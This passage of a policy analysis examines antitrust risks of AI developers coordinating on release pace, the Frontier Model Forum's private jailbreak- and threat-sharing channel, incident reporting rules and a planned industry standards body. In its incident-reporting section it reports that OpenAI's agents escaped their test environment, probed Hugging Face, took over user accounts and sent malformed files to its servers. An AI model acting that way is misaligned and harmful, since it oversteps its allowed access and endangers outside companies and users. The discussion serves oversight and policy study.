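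The Supreme Court rejected that defence without considering whether it was true, holding that the rule of reason does not let a court decide whether competition is good for a particular industry. The Court added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. It held that arguments against competition in an industry should be made to Congress, which can create an exemption.

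AI developers could try to avoid that precedent by arguing that a pacing agreement improves the product, since customers want models that stay under control. But the engineering society lost even though its members' clients wanted safe bridges. A better defence would rest on a specific joint project, such as a shared test no company could build alone, with a short delay while the companies run it. A court would then ask whether the project needed the delay.

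A court might also decline to apply the per se rule, because judges usually reserve it for kinds of agreement they know well and nobody has tried a pacing agreement before. Holland & Knight notes that the wording would matter, because a promise to slow down together looks very different from a promise to invest together in safety research while each company sets its own schedule. But a good cause doesn't rule out the per se rule. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court applied it to lawyers who had jointly refused to take new cases for poor defendants until the city raised the lawyers' pay, even though better pay might well have improved their clients' defence.

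### How a Forum message could become evidence

As publicly described, the Forum's agreement does not cover a common schedule, a limit on training or a joint decision to delay a model, and it does not commit members to act on a warning. The defendants include SpaceXAI, which is not a Forum member, and do not include the members Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

Suppose, however, that in August a member had told the others through the Forum that its unreleased model could break into well-defended networks, and that in September two of them had postponed their own launches and their chief executives had called for a slower pace. Even if the warning was a proper use of the agreement and each delay had a good technical reason, a plaintiff could present the three events in order and ask a jury to infer that each company had learned from the warning that it could wait without falling behind its rivals.

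The confidentiality of the Forum's channel would not keep the message out of court. If the case survived a motion to dismiss, the judge could order the companies to hand over relevant messages, usually under an order that limits who may read them. The message would not prove an agreement by itself. *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986) requires plaintiffs to present evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently, and a technical warning is as consistent with independent safety decisions as with an agreement.

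The content of the surrounding messages would therefore matter a great deal. A message such as "We found this ability, and here is how to test for it" would support the companies' account, while "We found this ability and will hold the model until spring" would support the plaintiffs'. A reply of "that seems wise, we'll do the same" would come close to proving the plaintiffs' case. Members could reduce the risk by keeping discussion of pace out of the Forum's channel and recording their own reasons when they delay a model. OpenAI, for example, can point to its internal tests to explain why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

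### A waiver, a safe harbor or an exemption

Mondaq warns against treating the different forms of legal protection as interchangeable. Amodei asked for a "waiver", which in ordinary use could mean any of them, but each would affect the subscribers' lawsuit very differently.

| Protection | What it is | Would it stop a private lawsuit? |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | A statute that removes liability | Yes, for the conduct it covers |
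| Safe harbor | A defined zone in which conduct is protected | Only if Congress creates it |
| Guidance | An agency's statement of how it will enforce the law | No, though a judge may find it persuasive |

Informal approval from officials would protect the companies no better than guidance would. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about and gone along with their buying programmes. The Supreme Court held that the officials could not confer immunity by tolerating the programmes, because Congress had not given them the power to grant it.

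Congress has given officials that power in some fields. Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, they can sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence purposes, and participants get a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it for medical supplies in 2020. A version for AI would have officials attend the talks and keep them on record, which goes well beyond Amodei's suggestion that the government only enable them.

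### Who supports an exemption

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts about rival AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate releases. The most common answer was guidance without an exemption. The Chamber did not publish a count or say who gave which answer, so the answers show a range of expert views but not how widely each is held.

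The panellists who rejected an exemption gave different reasons. One thought the developers had already shown that their incentives would not keep AI safe, and wanted regulation in advance instead. Another accepted that fear of legal trouble might deter some useful cooperation, but thought special exceptions clutter the law and suggested a standard-setting organisation. A third pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A fourth preferred guidance, partly because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a statute. At least one other panellist was open to an exemption, arguing that explicit coordination without an exemption or guidance would put the law on "a slippery slope".

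Critics outside the panel focused more on who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a small group of commercially aligned companies writing them "behind an antitrust waiver". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse". Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous or defective products.

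Much of the disagreement is about whether a developer can slow down alone without falling too far behind its rivals. Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the Antitrust Division, told an interviewer that AI firms "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products. OpenAI's decision to shelve a flagship model supports his view. The July statement is evidence against it, as is Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. A company that won't wait alone might wait if its rivals did, but existing law makes an agreement to do so very risky.

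The companies don't have to write the agreement themselves. If the government sets the pace by law, each company must slow down without needing to promise its rivals anything, and smaller developers and customers get a say before the rule takes effect. A law takes longer, which Amodei gave as his reason for wanting voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

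By November, Amodei had moved some way towards legislation. The second step in his September essay was for companies in democratic countries to coordinate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described the same step as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI, and outlined a possible law that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Companies may lobby jointly for such a law without breaking the Sherman Act. Ferguson's worry about moats would still apply, because the largest developers could press for requirements that smaller rivals can't meet.

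## Extending the sharing beyond members and judging whether it works

The Forum's private channel connects six companies, although the founders also wanted it to reach governments and other outsiders. In its February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum announced four priorities for the next stage:

- a pilot of voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies;
- more secure channels, "as needed", among industry, governments and others;
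- tools that would help the wider field but are too sensitive to publish;
- practices that fit with other systems for passing on information, such as incident reporting.

By May, the Frontier Model Forum had written that it was working to include other frontier developers, but only to "explore" sharing with government partners.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the pilot had started. At the end of June, the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing page listed three updates, the newest being the May brief, and there is no known announcement since then of a new participant, a government partner or a privately distributed tool. The Forum may be running a pilot quietly, because a company might not want to reveal that it needs its rivals' warnings. Anyone can use the jailbreak rating framework that the Forum published in November, but it doesn't warn non-members about particular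 jailbreaks.

### Why opening the channel is hard

A small group is easier to trust. If a jailbreak shared among six firms leaks, the sender has five firms to suspect. With ten firms it has nine, and the number of pairs that have to trust each other rises from 15 to 45. The members also deal with one another repeatedly, so a firm that misuses a warning risks not receiving the next one. A newcomer has no record of dealing with the others, and a small developer may lack the security staff to protect a collection of working attacks.

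Competition law gives reasons both for and against opening the channel to outsiders. In *Northwest*, the office-supply cooperative case, the Supreme Court treated exclusive access to something rivals need as a reason for suspicion. The Forum's case for keeping the channel closed therefore weakens as the channel works better. An outsider today misses some early warnings but can still compete. That could change if the members build a collection of jailbreaks and test data that no developer could assemble alone, and if large customers start asking whether a supplier has access to it.

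Letting rivals in reduces that risk but makes an unlawful exchange more likely. If SpaceXAI joined, almost every leading American developer would receive the same messages, and customers would have fewer sellers to turn to if the members' plans converged. The subscribers' lawsuit already names SpaceXAI alongside three members, so the plaintiffs would probably scrutinize any new private channel among the four companies.

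An outsider has the strongest complaint when members withhold a defence, such as a warning about a jailbreak that also works on its model. Coordination is the bigger danger when a message describes a competitor's unreleased model. The Forum could therefore share information about vulnerabilities and threats with any developer that can protect it and accepts the limits on its use. It could keep information about capabilities of concern within a smaller group, or send outsiders the test method without anyone's results.

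If the terms allow a company to sign the agreement without joining the Forum, that company would have no say on the board that oversees the channel. To be fair, the Forum would need to give it notice of any changes and written reasons before cutting it off.

Some developers would be hard to include even on those terms. A member couldn't sensibly send evidence of adversarial distillation to a company it suspects of doing this, and American export rules may restrict sending technical warnings to foreign firms. Developers of open-weight models would also benefit less, because they can fix the next version but not the copies people have already downloaded.

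Sharing with a government agency raises fewer antitrust problems because the agency doesn't sell AI models. An agency that passed one firm's plans to another, however, would act as a go-between. The harder problem in the United States is finding a suitable agency. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026). Its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

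A developer that sent the centre a warning couldn't be sure who would read it or what they would do. The Commerce Department's order on Claude Fable 5 in June gives firms a concrete reason to worry about this. The public would also gain little as long as the centre publishes nothing.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum distinguishes between private sharing, formal incident reporting and incident response. The affected developer usually leads incident response, which means containing the incident and recovering from it.

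The July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, shows why the distinction is useful. The agents had started probing the site by 13 May, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* in The Straits Times. They took over two user accounts and sent unusually formatted files to the company's servers. Researchers who reviewed the activity found no evidence that the probing led to a breach.

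| Activity | Purpose | What it could have meant in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Learning and prevention | In May, describing the agents' behaviour to other developers and to Hugging Face |
| Incident reporting | Informing authorities | In July, notifying a regulator of the attack |
| Incident response | Containment and repair | Stopping the agents, closing their routes to the internet, cancelling stolen credentials |

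In the Forum's terms, the May probing was a precursor event, a minor incident that comes before a serious one. The Forum argues that voluntary sharing generally suits such events better than mandatory reporting, which could bring authorities so many reports that they miss the serious ones. It also warns that a duty to report doesn't give anyone the capacity to respond, and that very short deadlines produce unreliable reports.

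The Forum's worry that sharing could trigger a duty to report is realistic in California, where the frontier AI law gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to notify the state. A message warning five rivals about a problem would be evidence of when the sender knew of it. A recipient that used the warning to find the same problem in its own model might then have to report it too. Lawyers could therefore advise both firms against sharing.

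Firms also have reason to fear lawsuits. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public and citing the Hugging Face attack, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. The FTC is investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies disclosed and contained incidents involving their agents, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter strongly critical of the labs.

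But voluntary disclosure has a poor record. Reuters found that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them publicly. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that in November a group of experts advising California's governor recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. The shutdown power would depend on incident reporting, because a regulator can't respond to a problem it doesn't know about.

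Lawmakers could meet both concerns by making the duty to report depend only on whether a serious incident occurred. A message to rivals through the Forum would then neither create the duty nor satisfy it. Prosecutors could still use the message as evidence of what the developer knew, so lawmakers might also need to limit that use. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers a model, since it exempts threat indicators sent to the federal government from public-records requests and largely bars agencies from using them to regulate the sender.

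Precursor events need a different arrangement, because keeping them entirely private would hide warning signs from the people at risk. American aviation has a workable compromise. Pilots send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which isn't their regulator, and get some protection from penalties in return. NASA removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. AI reports would be harder to anonymise because there are so few frontier developers, but a similar system could at least publish the type of failure and the safeguard that missed it.

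### Did anyone use the channel for Hugging Face?

There is no public sign that OpenAI warned the other members through the Forum before or after the July attack. It couldn't have warned them in May, because it failed to detect the probing. A warning after it discovered the attack in July would have fitted the agreement well, since the Forum set it up for sharing information about threats and capabilities specific to frontier AI. Engineers at other firms could have used details of how the agents got out of their test environment and which early signals OpenAI missed.

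The absence of evidence doesn't show that OpenAI sent nothing, because the channel is confidential and the company faces litigation over the attack. If OpenAI sent a warning, the Forum could say so without revealing the contents. That would help the Forum's case, because the attack is the best-known recent example of the kind of risk the channel is meant to address.

Better use of the channel would not have reached Hugging Face, the company that most needed a warning in May, because it doesn't belong to the Forum. Reuters reports that OpenAI privately notified Hugging Face about the earlier activity after an independent researcher pointed it out. Agents can attack any company with a website, so expanding membership wouldn't cover every possible victim. Members need a direct way to warn companies outside the Forum, and the Forum could help by keeping a list of security contacts and a standard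 form.

### How an outsider could judge the results

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum claimed that sharing had supported its members' safety efforts. By May it was crediting sharing with concrete improvements, which is a much stronger claim, but it published no counts, cases or outside review to explain the change.

A few annual figures would make the claim easier to test:

| Figure | What it would help show | How it could mislead |
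|---|---|---|
| Items shared in each category, and how many firms sent them | Whether all six firms contribute | Firms could raise the count with trivial items |
| Median time from discovery to warning | Whether warnings arrive early enough to help | A sender may record the discovery late |
| Share of warnings that led to a fix, and the median time it took | Whether recipients act on what they get | A recipient might have found the flaw anyway |
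| Messages that lawyers blocked, cut or delayed | How much antitrust law hinders sharing | Engineers may not ask about messages they expect lawyers to refuse |
| Messages about unreleased models | How often members take the greatest legal risk | Firms may disagree about what counts as released |
| Suspected breaches of the limits on use | Whether members enforce the agreement | Misuse is hard to detect |

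The figure on lawyers' decisions would be especially useful outside the Forum. If lawyers had blocked 40 jailbreak warnings in a year, Meserole would have a strong case for clearer guidance. If they had blocked none and only removed launch dates from a few messages, those who think existing law is enough would look right.

The severity of jailbreaks would be a natural measure to track from year to year, but the baseline of the Forum's draft scale moves as tools improve. Tom's Hardware notes that a score of zero in 2026 may not be equivalent to a zero in 2028. A fall in the number of severe jailbreaks could result from safer models or from improvements in attackers' other tools.

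Someone outside the Forum would also need to check the figures. OpenAI's arrangement with outside evaluators shows how restricted access can limit such a review. In November it announced that staff from four organisations would work as "embedded assessors", after Altman promised evaluators access like that of employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

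A reviewer who saw only a selection of the Forum's messages would have a similar problem. The reviewer should be able to pick messages at random, read them in full, and check a recipient's records to see who opened each one and what they changed. The auditors that companies are hiring under the White House accord could do part of this work, but Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it.

Researchers could test the channel without the Forum's help. Suppose they found 40 new jailbreaks that worked on several developers' models. They could report 20, chosen at random, to a Forum member and the other 20 to a non-member, let each company pass the warning on, and retest all the public models every week. After a month, they would tell every developer about all 40. If the other members fixed the first 20 sooner, the channel would probably be the reason. The test would leave some models exposed for a few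 weeks, so the researchers should leave out the most dangerous techniques.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are planning a separate standards body. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a similar body in July 2026, citing FINRA as an example, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*. The three companies have held several working-group meetings about their planned body since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). OpenAI publicly confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

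Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. That effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House told the companies to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved. They now plan to start an AI safety organization without the government and have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

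An aggregator reported in October that such a body had already launched, but no launch had been confirmed by 4 December. The companies' target was to launch it by early 2027. They had considered several people to lead it, including Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, but 李 reports that they had not yet approached everyone on their list.

According to Asianet Newsable, the Authority would support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also write guidelines for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their voluntary safety commitments, and set qualifications for auditors. The working group was still debating whether the Authority should also test models itself, because some members thought the Commerce Department's centre lacked the resources.

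| | The Forum | The planned Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Helps members exchange warnings and describes good practice | Would set standards for tests, incident reports and auditors |
| Role in testing | Publishes methods and funds outside research | Would support outside testers and might run tests |
| Effect on outsiders | They miss private warnings | They might face evaluation under standards they did not write |
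| Power over developers | No known power over models or release dates | Stan reports that its enforcement powers are unsettled |

The Forum could handle private warnings while the Authority sets rules for formal reports. It is unclear who would receive those reports. If they went only to the Authority, the companies would be reporting to an organisation they had created, and regulators and the public would gain little.

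The Authority would also raise harder competition questions than the Forum's channel. 李 reports that the first round of evaluations was not expected to include Meta or many developers of open models, although the Authority's standards could apply to them later. Some people in the industry worry that the Authority could become a barrier to entry. A firm that fails an evaluation might lose customers who require a pass, whereas missing a jailbreak warning doesn't stop a firm from selling its model.

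The standards could also become a limit on development. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers commit to common capability limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. The Authority would be an obvious place to set such limits, but a promise by rivals to obey them would be a pacing agreement, no matter which organisation recorded it.

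The White House accord provides another setting for such talks, as its signatories are to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that this clause could matter most if it works as the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted. It probably doesn't, because under the 1940 petrol-price ruling, officials' approval gives no antitrust immunity without authority from Congress.

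California's advisers would avoid much of this problem by having the state set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. Companies could still compare test methods and propose rules to the state, and a developer outside the Authority could argue against those rules in public before they took effect.
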